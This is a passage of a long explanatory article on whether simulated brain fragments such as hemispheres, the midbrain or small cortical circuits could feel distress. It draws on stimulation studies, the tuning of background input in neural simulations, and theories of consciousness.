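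In 28 of these people, the team also sent single pulses into the same sites and recorded which other areas responded. Whether stimulating a site evoked a bodily experience depended largely on the site's connection with the posterior insula. Sites a few millimetres away that lacked this connection evoked no such experience. Lyu and colleagues did not cut any connections, so these sites may have differed in some other way. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that stimulating the cingulate produces an experience by engaging other regions. If so, a simulated cingulate cortex without an insula might process the same input without any feeling.

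Evidence from brain damage is limited in a different way. Roger's case shows that a brain can suffer without three particular regions, but not that any part of what remained could suffer in isolation. Regions may also substitute for one another. Suppose that either the insula or the touch-processing cortex is enough to make pain unpleasant. People who lose only one would still suffer, so neither region would look necessary, but someone who loses both might not suffer. Roger's unusually large injury rules out some such combinations, but too much of his cortex survived to show that the brainstem and thalamus are enough. Children with hydranencephaly come closer to testing that, but they cannot report what they feel.

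### Which fragments contain the likely machinery

The four kinds of fragment below are ordered by the strength of the evidence that they contain machinery for distress. The ratings concern what that machinery can do in a connected brain. There is no direct evidence that any of the four could feel distress in isolation.

| Fragment | Candidate machinery | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
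| Whole hemisphere | Insula, cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex; often the amygdala and hippocampus | Stimulation evokes pain, fear, anxiety and depression; people with one working hemisphere can suffer | Strong |
| Midbrain | Periaqueductal grey; fibres in and around the substantia nigra | Stimulation evokes fear and, in one patient, despair; Roger suffered with a largely intact brainstem | Moderate |
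| Insula | Posterior part for pain, front half for anxiety | Stimulation evokes both, but Roger suffered without nearly all of it | Moderate as a trigger, weak as a source |
| Visual cortex | None known | Stimulation can evoke harmless visual sensations; one patient felt fear from the fusiform gyrus, probably through other regions | Very weak |

The hemisphere ranks first because it contains most of the candidates in the cortex, so the ranking holds whichever of them is correct. This assumes that distress arises in the cortex. If *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* is right, a hemisphere without a brainstem would lack the essential machinery for pain, and the midbrain would be the greater concern despite being much smaller.

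How much concern a fragment warrants can also depend on where modellers draw its boundary. The visual system continues along the underside of the temporal lobe, close to the hippocampus and amygdala. If modellers extended a simulated visual cortex to include these structures, it would contain sites where stimulation has caused fear, and the case for concern would be closer to that for the insula.

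## The activity state of simulated fragments

A fragment that contains machinery for distress is unlikely to feel any while its neurons are silent, and probably less likely than usual while they produce slow waves. Living cortex tends to enter one of these states when it loses its inputs. A simulated fragment need not do so, because modellers replace the missing input and adjust it until the neurons fire roughly as they do in a living animal.

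### How a simulated neuron fires

Many large models use a simple type of neuron called "leaky integrate-and-fire". The software keeps track of one voltage for each neuron. Incoming current raises the voltage, which leaks back towards its resting value when the current stops. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage returns to the starting point for a moment. Between spikes, the voltage follows this equation:

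τₘ · dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R · I

V is the voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τₘ sets how quickly the voltage responds. Under a steady current, the voltage settles at R × I above rest, unless it reaches the threshold first.

*Model description*, from the neuroscience institute INM-6 in Jülich, Germany, gives typical values for a simulated neuron. The neuron rests at −65 mV, fires at −50 mV and has a resistance of 40 megaohms. Its voltage therefore has to rise by 15 mV for it to fire, which takes a steady current of at least 375 picoamperes (pA). A spike from one excitatory neuron causes a current that starts at about 87.8 pA and fades within a few milliseconds. This raises the voltage by at most 0.15 mV, so about 100 such spikes would have to arrive together to make a resting neuron fire.

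A simulated neuron of this type stays at rest until it receives input. Living neurons can become active without outside input because they release transmitter spontaneously, which starts bursts of activity in isolated slabs of cortex. A simulated slab stays silent unless modellers add such releases or some other input.

### A patch of cortex with artificial input

In *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features*, Potjans and Diesmann (2011) used these neurons to model the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface. The circuit has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each of its four layers has a group of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and a group of inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. Potjans and Diesmann estimated the probability of a connection between each pair of groups,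 mostly from studies of rats and cats, and connected neurons at random according to those probabilities. The circuit is therefore a simulation, not an emulation, by the strict definition.

The modellers calculated that about three quarters of the synapses in such a patch come from neurons inside it. The rest come from the thalamus and from cortex further away. To replace this outside input, they gave each neuron between 1,500 and 2,900 outside synapses, depending on its type, and sent random spikes to each synapse at an average of 8 per second. The number of synapses is based on anatomy, but the modellers can change the rate.

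The average effect of this background drive on a neuron is:

mean depolarisation = R × I × τ × K × ν

Depolarisation is the rise in voltage above rest. R is the resistance (40 megaohms), I is the initial current from one spike (87.8 pA), τ is the time constant with which that current fades (0.5 ms), K is the number of outside synapses, and ν is the rate of spikes at each one. An excitatory neuron in layer 5 has 2,000 outside synapses, so the calculation for it has three steps:

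1. The neuron receives 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 outside spikes per second.
2. Each spike delivers a charge of 87.8 pA × 0.5 ms, which adds up to an average current of about 702 pA.
3. With a resistance of 40 megaohms, that current would raise the voltage by about 28 mV, far beyond the 15 mV needed to fire.

At 4 spikes per second, the average current would be 351 pA and the voltage would rise by about 14 mV, just short of the threshold. If the modellers supplied this drive as a constant current, the neuron would never fire. With random spikes, the voltage would fluctuate by about 1 mV around its average, so the neuron would still fire sometimes. Halving one setting can therefore leave the background drive too weak to make this neuron fire steadily.

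The table extends the calculation to each layer's excitatory neurons and compares the firing rates in the full circuit with rates Potjans and Diesmann collected from awake mice, rats, rabbits and squirrels.

| Layer | Outside synapses per neuron | Rise from background drive at 8 per second | Rise at 4 per second | Spikes per second in the model | Spikes per second in awake animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
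| 2/3 | 1,600 | 22 mV | 11 mV | 0.9 | Below 1 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 30 mV | 15 mV (just below threshold) | 4.5 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 28 mV | 14 mV | 7.6 | 1.7 to 7 |
| 6 | 2,900 | 41 mV | 20 mV | 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The calculated rises leave out the circuit's own connections, especially its inhibition. Most inhibitory synapses are four times as strong as excitatory ones, and the circuit's net effect is to inhibit its neurons. A layer 5 neuron that received only a steady 702 pA would fire about 100 times per second, but in the full circuit these neurons average 7.6. At 4 spikes per second, neurons in layer 6 would still receive enough drive to fire and would excite neurons in other layers, so the calculation doesn't imply that the whole circuit would fall silent.

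With the standard settings, the neurons fire irregularly and with little synchrony, so the circuit is in a wake-like state. In layer 2/3, its firing rates are close to those of awake animals, but in layer 4 they are more than three times the highest figure in the comparison.

### What the input does and what the wiring does

Background drive produces awake-like activity only in a circuit with suitable wiring. In the brain, certain connections between layers go mainly to inhibitory neurons. When Potjans and Diesmann removed this preference from their circuit, firing rates and synchrony rose steeply. Implausibly strong inhibition brought the activity back under control, but some layers then fired too fast relative to others. They also ran the original circuit 100 times with different numbers of outside synapses. In 85 per cent of the runs, excitatory neurons still fired fastest in layer 5,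 and more slowly in layers 2/3 and 6 than in layer 4. The wiring therefore determines much of the pattern of activity, although the circuit needs the drive to be active at all.

The drive does not need to carry any information. Potjans and Diesmann obtained similar activity when they replaced the random spikes with a constant current. INM-6 now uses constant current in its own version of the model, because it takes less computing power and can be reproduced exactly.

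Turning off the drive does not put this circuit into a sleep-like state either. The model's neurons have no equivalent of the potassium outflow that causes OFF-periods, so they lack the usual mechanism for slow waves. They stay silent without input and fire as they would in an awake brain when they get enough of it. To produce sleep-like activity, a modeller would have to add a mechanism for it to the neurons.

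People run this circuit often, usually for reasons unrelated to its activity state. *Building on models* reports that outside researchers first used it as a benchmark in 2010. Engineers have also used it to test specialised computer chips, as in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*.

### A detailed circuit that was silent at first

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modelled cortex in much more detail. The model's neurons have realistic branches and many types of ion channel, each with its own density along the cell. Markram and colleagues published the first full circuit in 2015. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes it as a model of a two-week-old rat's cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Markram and colleagues found that changing the calcium level around the cells could shift the activity between a synchronous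 and an asynchronous state.

The successor is the 4.2-million-neuron model of rat cortex described earlier. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) report that their initial simulations "produced no activity". They estimated that the model lacked about twice as many synapses as it contained. The smaller portion in which they first tuned the input lacked about seven times as many as it contained.

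The team replaced this input with an artificial conductance in the body of each neuron. A conductance acts like open channels in the membrane, so the current it produces depends on the neuron's voltage at that moment. The conductance fluctuated randomly around a set average, independently in each neuron. When all neurons had the same settings, some groups became highly active while others stayed silent, or the entire network burst at once. The researchers therefore wrote a program to find separate settings for the excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each layer:

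1. They took the firing rates of each group from recordings in living animals.
2. Electrodes tend to overestimate these rates by an unknown amount, so they set ten possible targets, from 10 to 100 per cent of the recorded values.
3. The program simulated a few seconds of activity for each target, compared the result with the target and adjusted the conductances.
4. It repeated this until the rates matched, which took five rounds for the first set of targets.

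The groups that needed the most conductance were those with the most missing synapses, so the settings were not arbitrary. But the program adjusted them until firing rates were lifelike, so it is unsurprising that the finished model has such rates. The model's more informative successes are those the team did not tune the input to produce, such as reproducing how activity spread to neighbouring areas after a simulated touch.

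The model's synchrony could change even when its firing rates were fixed. Shared rises and falls in activity increased when the injected input was less noisy, and when calcium was raised from 1.05 to 1.1 millimolar, which makes synapses stronger and more reliable. One of the 60 simulations, which combined the higher calcium level, the least noise and the full recorded firing rates, produced all-or-nothing bursts across the network. Isbister and colleagues say these bursts may be characteristic of epilepsy. Estimates of calcium in the living brain span the same narrow range, so modellers could put a fragment into a seizure-like state without choosing an implausible calcium level.

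Isbister and colleagues also disconnected the neurons from one another while leaving the injected input on. Firing rates changed least in the upper layers and most in the deeper ones, so activity in the upper layers depended more on the artificial input and less on the connections between neurons. An observer who saw only the firing rates could not tell which of the two was driving the activity, but this could matter a great deal if experience depends on neurons influencing one another.

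A similar program could keep the artificial input to an emulated brainstem from resembling signals of suffocation or injury, but only if the program had resting firing rates for each kind of input. Averages for an entire layer or nucleus might obscure the activity of a small group of neurons that signals damage.

### Switching a model between sleep and waking

Some models can produce both slow waves and a wake-like state. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* reviews two early examples. Bazhenov and colleagues simulated hundreds of neurons in the thalamus and cortex, which could fire either in synchronised bursts or steadily and out of step with one another. In 2005, Hill and Tononi simulated more than 65,000 neurons to explain which currents through the cell membrane generate slow waves.

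Later models often switch states by changing adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less responsive after firing. In living cortex, adaptation comes largely from potassium flowing out of neurons, which arousal chemicals reduce. *Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep* (2021) describes a network that moves from a wake-like state to deep sleep and back. The network imitates the effects of acetylcholine through changes to the adaptation of its excitatory neurons and the strength of their synapses, but it does not include the cells that release acetylcholine.

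Gaglioti, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Slow wave generation and propagation in a model of brain lesions*, show how one number can control the state. The group includes researchers who recorded slow waves in disconnected hemispheres and around small wounds. Their model does not represent individual neurons, but treats each area of cortex as a population with an average voltage and firing rate. They added a variable, ω, that slowly follows the population's recent firing and reduces its response to further input:

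effective input = input − g · ω

The number g sets the strength of adaptation. If g is zero, past firing has no effect. As g increases, a period of activity makes the population less and less responsive until it falls silent. During the silence, ω decays and the population becomes sensitive again, so a new period of activity can begin. The team tried values of g from 0 to 60 in a single isolated population:

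- Below about 9, the population stayed active, with a rhythm of about 10 Hz like that of relaxed wakefulness.
- Between about 9 and 39, it alternated between activity and silence, as cortex does in deep sleep.
- Above about 39, it stayed almost entirely in the silent phase.

Even the "isolated" population received constant background input and a little random noise. These results therefore show how adaptation affects a population that already has some drive, and they leave open whether cortex could stay awake with no input at all.

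The team then connected two populations and set g to 11.5 in both. With strong connections, both stayed in the wake-like state. Halving the connection strength produced slow waves, and cutting the connections left each population silent about 35 per cent of the time. Losing input from other parts of the cortex can therefore cause slow waves even if adaptation stays the same. This could explain why slow waves appear near small brain wounds in people whose arousal systems still work.

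In a network of 80 areas, wired according to brain scans of 88 healthy people, removing one area caused slow waves in others. Areas close to the damage were usually affected most, as in the patients with small burns. The match supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since damaged tissue can also cause slow waves in ways the model leaves out.

A simulated fragment's activity depends on both settings together. At a g of 11.5, cutting the connections puts a population into slow waves, but at a g of 5 it stays wake-like. A faithful copy of a disconnected hemisphere could therefore end up in either state, depending on g, which its wiring does not specify. Images of preserved tissue do not show how strongly arousal chemicals were suppressing adaptation when the brain was alive. The modellers would have to choose a value for g, and would probably choose a low one if they tuned the copy to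 match recordings from an awake animal.

The same approach works across an entire simulated cortex. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) combines populations of adapting neurons into a model of the human brain that can produce both sleep-like and wake-like activity. Adaptation similarly generates slow waves in the model from *Spatiotemporal Patterns of Adaptation-Induced Slow Oscillations in a Whole-Brain Model* (2022). Both models can reproduce large-scale rhythms with far less detail than an emulation would need, so a realistic rhythm is a poor guide to how much of a brain a model contains.

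### How large simulated fragments have become

The largest detailed simulations now cover a mouse's entire cortex. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The software calculates voltages and ion flows in many parts of each branching neuron. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a "resting state".

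Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks simulating a brain the size of a monkey's is technically feasible, but says that making the simulation realistic would take much more data and model building. The model also covers only the cortex, so it has no arousal system. The resting state in the video is therefore not evidence that the simulated cortex is awake in the way a mouse is.

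The closest existing model to a disconnected human hemisphere is much sparser. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) represents each area of one hemisphere by a single layered column with a surface area of one square millimetre. When the connections between areas are strong enough, the model reproduces some features of human firing patterns and of the correlations between regions seen in brain scans. Real isolated hemispheres also keep such correlations while they produce slow waves, so the correlations are weak evidence about which state the model is in.

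The fruit fly model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) combines the brain's wiring with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons but adds no background drive, so it has no activity until someone stimulates it. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* used the same model and gives its standard values. Each neuron rests 7 mV below its threshold, and each synapse has a strength of 0.275 mV, so a resting neuron needs spikes through at least 26 synapses in quick succession to fire. The researchers stimulated chosen neurons for one second at a time and counted any other neuron that fired at all as activated.

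A living fly's brain is active without prompting from an experimenter, and other modellers have tried to reproduce this. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes a simulation of 20,089 fly neurons in a resting state. The two models use different wiring data, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they show that modellers of the same species can start from either silence or ongoing activity, depending on what they want to study.

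If a fly model were connected to a simulated body, signals from the simulated legs, eyes and mouthparts could replace the experimenter's stimulation, and the model's movements would affect its later input. But its neurons would still not respond to arousal chemicals unless the modellers added that response, so a body alone would not give the model periods of sleep and waking.

| Model | What it contains | What it leaves out |
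| --- | --- | --- |
| Potjans and Diesmann | One square millimetre of generic sensory cortex | Branching cells, adaptation, learning; all arousal cells and their chemistry |
| Isbister and colleagues | Eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex that process touch | The rest of the cortex; the arousal cells |
| Gaglioti and colleagues | 80 areas of human cortex, as averages | Individual neurons; everything below the cortex, with one number in place of arousal chemistry |
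| *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* | A small column for each area of one human hemisphere | Most of each area; the other hemisphere; the arousal cells |
| University of Electro-Communications | The entire mouse cortex | Everything below the cortex, including most arousal cells |
| Shiu and colleagues | Wiring of the fruit fly's brain | Ongoing activity, a body, and differences between neurons in threshold |

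The fly model covers an entire brain, including the cells that regulate sleep and waking, but each spike in it affects the receiving neuron for only a few milliseconds. Arousal chemicals change how readily a neuron responds, often for much longer, so adding more neurons would not reproduce their effects. If modellers traced a human brainstem and treated all its synapses as fast, the arousal cells would be present but could not do their normal job. The model might then need background drive or a manual change in adaptation, just as a model without a brainstem does.

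### Why wake-like firing in a model is weak evidence

Wake-like firing is good evidence of consciousness in a person because it usually comes from a working arousal system acting on a largely intact brain. In a simulated fragment, modellers can produce it by adjusting settings, without a working arousal system or a largely intact brain. Suppose they succeed with 90 per cent of fragments, and equally often whether or not a fragment is capable of experience. Someone who gave a particular fragment a 5 per cent chance of being capable of experience should still give it 5 per cent after seeing wake-like firing, because the firing was equally likely either way.

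Within limits, modellers can also remove much of a circuit without greatly changing its firing pattern. INM-6 explains how to shrink the Potjans and Diesmann circuit so that it runs on a laptop. If a modeller keeps a quarter of each neuron's synapses and doubles their strength, the fluctuations in the neuron's input stay the same size. Adding a constant current equal to half the original average input then restores the average. If experience depends on which neurons communicate with which, this procedure could remove something essential to it without changing the usual signs of wakefulness.

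Wake-like firing might be more informative in a traced emulation, because its builders would have copied the connections instead of drawing them at random, and Potjans and Diesmann found that wiring matters. If a traced hemisphere reached a stable wake-like state with little tuning, that would be some evidence that the copy was accurate. An accurate copy might in turn be more likely to share the original's capacity for experience, if software can have experiences at all. But the evidence for that capacity would come mainly from how well the copy matched the original in detail, since a much cruder model can also produce wake-like firing.

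A fragment's activity state can matter even when it is poor evidence of the fragment's capabilities. If OFF-periods prevent experience, a setting that removes them removes one obstacle to experience. This may make little difference in a circuit of 77,000 neurons, because so much else is missing. For example, after a brief burst of thalamic input, activity in that circuit returns to its usual level before the last thalamic spikes arrive. In a complete hemisphere, lowering adaptation to make the activity look realistic could start an experience that slow waves would have prevented.

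## What theories of consciousness say about fragments

If changing one setting could start an experience in a simulated hemisphere, it matters what else an experience needs. Theories of consciousness disagree about this, mainly because they tie consciousness to different parts or processes of the brain. Most aim to explain perception in people with intact brains, so applying them to fragments takes some inference. Living tissue is the easiest place to start, because a theory can allow experience in a piece of living cortex but deny it to a software copy.

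### Broadcasting and self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, the brain processes many pieces of information at once unconsciously. One of them becomes conscious when it outcompetes the others and the brain broadcasts it to the systems for memory, planning, speech and action. Neurons with long fibres between the sensory, parietal and frontal areas carry the broadcast. The broadcast starts with "ignition", a sudden rise in activity across these areas that then sustains itself.

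*Two neural correlates of consciousness* (Block, 2005) describes an experiment that fits this account. People searched a rapid stream of images for two targets and rated on a continuous scale how visible the second one was. When the targets were 260 milliseconds apart, people almost always rated the second as either fully seen or not seen at all.

Bayne and colleagues write that, on global workspace theory, an island of awareness needs ignition in both frontal and parietal circuits, or in something that does the same job. An isolated patch of visual cortex has no other areas to broadcast to. An isolated hemisphere has the necessary areas, but slow waves would probably prevent ignition. Background drive could remove that obstacle. The drive carries no information, but the contents of the workspace can come from memory instead of the senses.

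A brainstem has neither frontal nor parietal cortex, but it might still count as "something that does the same job", since Merker thinks the upper brainstem also brings competing signals together to guide the whole animal.

According to higher-order theories, consciousness requires the brain to monitor its own states. Seeing red, for example, is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as seeing red. Many proponents think the prefrontal cortex produces such representations, so they would expect no consciousness in an isolated visual area but might expect some in an isolated hemisphere, which includes prefrontal cortex. On these theories, pain signals would not hurt unless another part of the brain represented them.

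Some versions also allow the brain to represent itself as being in a state it is not in. Under these versions, an isolated frontal lobe could feel pain without any of the areas that normally process injury, if random input happened to produce the right representation. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the lack of a pain pathway would not be enough to rule out pain in a fragment.

### Feedback within sensory cortex

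The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires much less of the brain. When a person sees something, signals travel from the primary visual cortex (V1) to more specialised areas. Those areas then send signals back, and Lamme holds that experience begins with this feedback.

Block describes an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh on the perception of motion. A magnetic pulse over V1 makes people see a stationary flash, and a pulse over MT/V5, an area that processes motion, makes them see a moving one. The experimenters arranged for the two flashes to overlap. When the pulse to V1 came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the pulse to MT/V5, people said that the flashes were mostly stationary. A signal takes about that long to return from MT/V5 to V1, so the pulse to V1 may have disrupted the feedback. Activity in MT/V5 doesn't seem to be enough for seeing motion unless V1 can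 respond to it.

Block also argues that people can have experiences that never reach the workspace. He cites a study in which monkeys earned a reward for looking towards a figure on a screen, or for keeping still when there was none. Neurons in V1 responded more strongly to the figure than to its background. When the figure was conspicuous and empty screens were rare, this extra response occurred almost only when the monkey looked towards it. When the figure was fainter or empty screens were common, the extra response was equally strong whether the monkey looked or not. Block suggests that the monkeys sometimes saw the figure but were not confident enough to act. The extra response also disappears under anaesthesia, which fits his reading. But the response could equally be an unconscious signal that helps produce an experience elsewhere, and monkeys cannot tell us which it is.

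If feedback within sensory cortex is enough for consciousness, an isolated region containing V1 and the motion area might see movement. A small circuit is a weaker candidate, because it has local feedback but lacks the separate levels of processing that Lamme's theory describes. The theory gives little reason to expect distress in either, since seeing movement need not feel bad.

### Integrated information

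Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, who set out the current version, write that in principle it applies to any set of units in a particular state. Roughly, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of units, such as neurons, and note which of them are active.
2. Work out how strongly the set's present state constrains its own past and future states.
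3. Find the division of the set that weakens this influence least, and measure the loss. If there is no loss, the set is not a single system.
4. Compare overlapping sets. Only the one that would lose most is conscious.

Nobody can do this for a piece of cortex because there are too many ways to divide it into two groups. A set of n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions. Ten units have 511, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The Potjans and Diesmann circuit has over 77,000 neurons.

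Bayne and colleagues note that the theory predicts consciousness by degrees, so even a small piece of living cortex might be slightly conscious. Cutting a piece out could also create a new subject. According to the theory, a patch of cortex in a working brain has no experience of its own because it belongs to a larger system that integrates more information. Once isolated, the patch is no longer part of that system and could have its own experience.

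On IIT, a silent fragment could also have experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that inactive elements count, because a neuron that could have fired but did not still constrains what happens next. It therefore matters why a fragment is silent. IIT would predict little or no experience in an isolated slab, because its neurons sit so far below their firing voltage that they have little influence on each other. But under the theory, a piece of cortex that arousal chemicals kept ready to fire could have experiences without any activity.

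### Feeling, the body and the world

Jaak Panksepp, who studied play in rats without a cortex, argued that emotional feelings come from circuits below the cortex that all mammals share, including those for fear, rage and the distress of separation. His main evidence was that stimulating these circuits produces emotional behaviour, and that animals will work to turn the stimulation on or off. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms goes further and argues that all consciousness is fundamentally feeling. He holds that the upper brainstem generates feelings when the body's needs go unmet, and that the cortex supplies perceptions and thoughts that become conscious only through this process.

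Solms relies partly on the fact that small brainstem injuries cause coma. That fact is equally compatible with the brainstem only switching on consciousness that other regions produce. The animals' efforts to turn off a current are better evidence of unpleasant feeling, but most of them had an intact cortex, which could have contributed to the feeling.

Solms's theory implies that a hemisphere without a brainstem feels nothing, whatever its neural activity. It also implies that a brainstem alone could be conscious, and that its experiences would be feelings, some of them bad. Of the theories covered here, it connects consciousness most closely with distress.

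Externalists hold that the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain into the body and the environment. Bayne and colleagues point out that an externalist is unlikely to accept that even a complete brain could be an island of awareness. Externalists have difficulty explaining why some people remember vivid experiences from near-total paralysis, although they can answer that these people were not completely isolated and had already lived ordinary lives for years.

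Connecting a simulated brainstem to a simulated body that breathes normally could protect it by removing the signals of suffocation. But it would also supply the interaction that externalists think experience requires, so it might make an unconscious model conscious. The change would be an improvement only if the body kept working normally.

### Predictions for the four fragments

The table assumes that each fragment fires much as it would in an awake brain and that what it is made of does not matter. Most entries are inferences from what each theory requires.

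| Theory | Small cortical circuit | Cortical region | Hemisphere without its arousal system | Brainstem without cortex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global workspace | No | No, unless it can broadcast between frontal and parietal areas | Possible | Unlikely |
| Recurrent processing | Doubtful | Possible in sensory cortex | Likely | Unclear, because the theory concerns sensory cortex |
| Higher-order | No | Only if it can represent its own states | Possible | Unlikely |
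| Integrated information | A very small amount | Some | Probably more | Some, amount unknown |
| Panksepp and Solms | No | No | No | Yes, including distress |
| Externalism | No | No | No | Only with a body and surroundings |

The theories differ least over a small, silent circuit. It broadcasts nothing, sends no feedback, represents nothing about itself and has no circuits for emotion, so every theory except IIT implies that it has no experience. Under IIT it might have some, but only if its neurons could still influence one another.

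The theories differ most on a lone hemisphere with background drive and a brainstem alone. Under workspace and higher-order theories, the hemisphere is the better candidate for consciousness, while Solms's theory rules it out and favours the brainstem. Evidence for a cortical theory therefore increases concern about the hemisphere and reduces concern about the brainstem. A model that joined the two would meet the anatomical requirements of nearly every theory in the table, so adding a brainstem to make a hemisphere more realistic could also make distress much more likely.

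### Whether local activity is enough

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two of these theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for up to a second and a half. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

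The results give some support to the idea that local activity at the back of the brain carries the content of experience. In people with electrodes implanted in their brains, a program could use posterior activity to tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the picture stayed on the screen. With prefrontal activity, its accuracy was about 70 per cent, and it could tell them apart for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The direction a face was turned was also usually detectable in posterior cortex but mostly not in prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory had predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, but the team generally found none.

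Other results count against local theories. IIT predicted that areas within the posterior cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted, but they did not. Ferrante and colleagues say this also challenges other theories that make the same prediction. The interpretation is still disputed, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

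The experiment cannot show that posterior cortex alone would be enough, because every participant had a whole brain. Block's paper has a text box headed "Area MT/V5 in a bottle?", where he writes that nobody would think feedback between V1 and the motion area, isolated from the rest of the brain, was enough for an experience of motion. But he thinks the same feedback in a working brain is probably what makes an experience one of motion rather than, say, of a face.

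He reconciles the two claims by distinguishing the core basis of an experience from its total basis. The core basis is the activity that makes one experience different from another. The total basis is everything that together suffices for the experience, including whatever else the brain has to provide. An isolated motion area would have only the core basis.

Block treats it as obvious that the isolated areas in the bottle would have no experience, and does not argue for it. Someone who accepts IIT could disagree, since the areas would still influence each other and might have a faint experience. Lamme's theory is compatible with Block's view only if it adds a requirement beyond feedback. If that requirement is only that the neurons receive enough excitation to stay responsive, background drive might meet it, and a simulated motion area would then satisfy the theory's conditions for experience.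 The thought experiment is therefore reassuring only to someone who already knows which conditions the isolated areas lack.

Block suggests asking how much of a normal brain one could remove without ending the experience. He thinks one could remove the areas that make experiences available for reasoning and report. His example is a study in which Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas from one hemisphere of monkeys and cut off visual input to the other. The monkeys did not respond to what was in front of them, at least for a while. But if the limbic system on the damaged side was intact, they moved their eyes and heads as if looking around, whereas monkeys without V1 stare fixedly.

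These movements are weak evidence of sight, because the midbrain can direct the eyes without visual experience. The monkeys also kept their brainstems and a second hemisphere. At most, the study suggests that a visual system with limbic and brainstem support could see without the frontal lobe on its side. Such a system is still a much larger fragment than the one in the bottle.

Even if an isolated motion area had some experience, it might not be of motion. The philosopher Madary discusses Alva Noë and Evan Thompson's argument that many researchers assume that what a brain area represents matches what the person experiences. Neurons in the motion area respond to movement in a certain direction at a certain place, but a person sees a moving object against a background, from a point of view. The neurons' usual role is therefore an unreliable guide to what they would experience alone, and to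 whether that experience would be neutral.

### A brain divided step by step

A motion area in a bottle has lost both its connections and its normal input. Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, published in 1981, imagines a case in which only the connections go. A young man's body is decaying, so his friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and stimulate it to produce pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends want the experiences to continue, and the solutions they consider become steadily more extreme:

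1. They think of linking the hemispheres by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late.
2. They give each hemisphere a device that plays the impulses it would have received from the other half, with the right timing. The hemispheres no longer affect each other.
3. Since neither half depends on the other, they see no need to run both at the same time, or even on the same day.
4. Over the next thousand years, their successors divide the brain further, until every neuron has its own bath and its own recording.
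5. Someone realises that one neuron can stand in for all others of its type. One neuron of each type, firing once, would then be enough for every possible experience.

The last conclusion is absurd, so at least one earlier step must have removed something essential. At each stage, a character, Cassander, objects that the friends are discarding a condition that experience might need, such as closeness, causal connection or timing. The others always reply that a neuron cannot detect where its impulses come from.

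The single, whole-brain experience most plausibly ends at the second step. A change in one hemisphere would affect what the other did next if the link were working, but not if recordings had replaced it. Under IIT, the halves would count as two systems from that point. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* reaches a similar result by a different route, requiring a system to behave correctly across many possible inputs and disturbances, not just along one recorded run.

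Each half might still feel something, because the neurons inside it still drive one another as they did before the accident. If one hemisphere can support an experience, the second step might turn one subject into two, and experience would disappear only later, as the pieces became too small. Zuboff's story gives no reason to expect a sharp boundary, and the point at which experience would end differs between theories. Under workspace theory, it would probably end once frontal and parietal areas were in separate baths, while under recurrent processing theory it might continue until the visual areas were separated from one another.

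Parts of this story are practical in software. The delay that made the wires unworkable need not matter, because one computer can pause its part of the simulation until signals arrive from another. An emulation could therefore run on many machines and keep all its internal connections. Modellers could also record every signal that a hemisphere receives in a whole-brain emulation, then run the hemisphere alone and feed it the recording. If the software is deterministic, the hemisphere's neurons would fire exactly as they did in the whole-brain emulation.

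A hemisphere that receives a recording of its missing input would deserve more concern than one that receives random spikes, because the spikes match only the average amount of that input, while the recording also preserves its pattern. If the whole emulation was frightened when the recording began, the hemisphere would repeat whatever its own neurons had contributed to the fear each time someone played the recording.

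### From tissue to software

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. If it is true, the predictions in the table also apply to any emulation that reproduces the relevant computations.

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes and criticises a well-known argument based on replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to inputs in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change. It seems strange that their experience could fade away while they went on describing it as normal, so proponents of the argument conclude that silicon can support experience.

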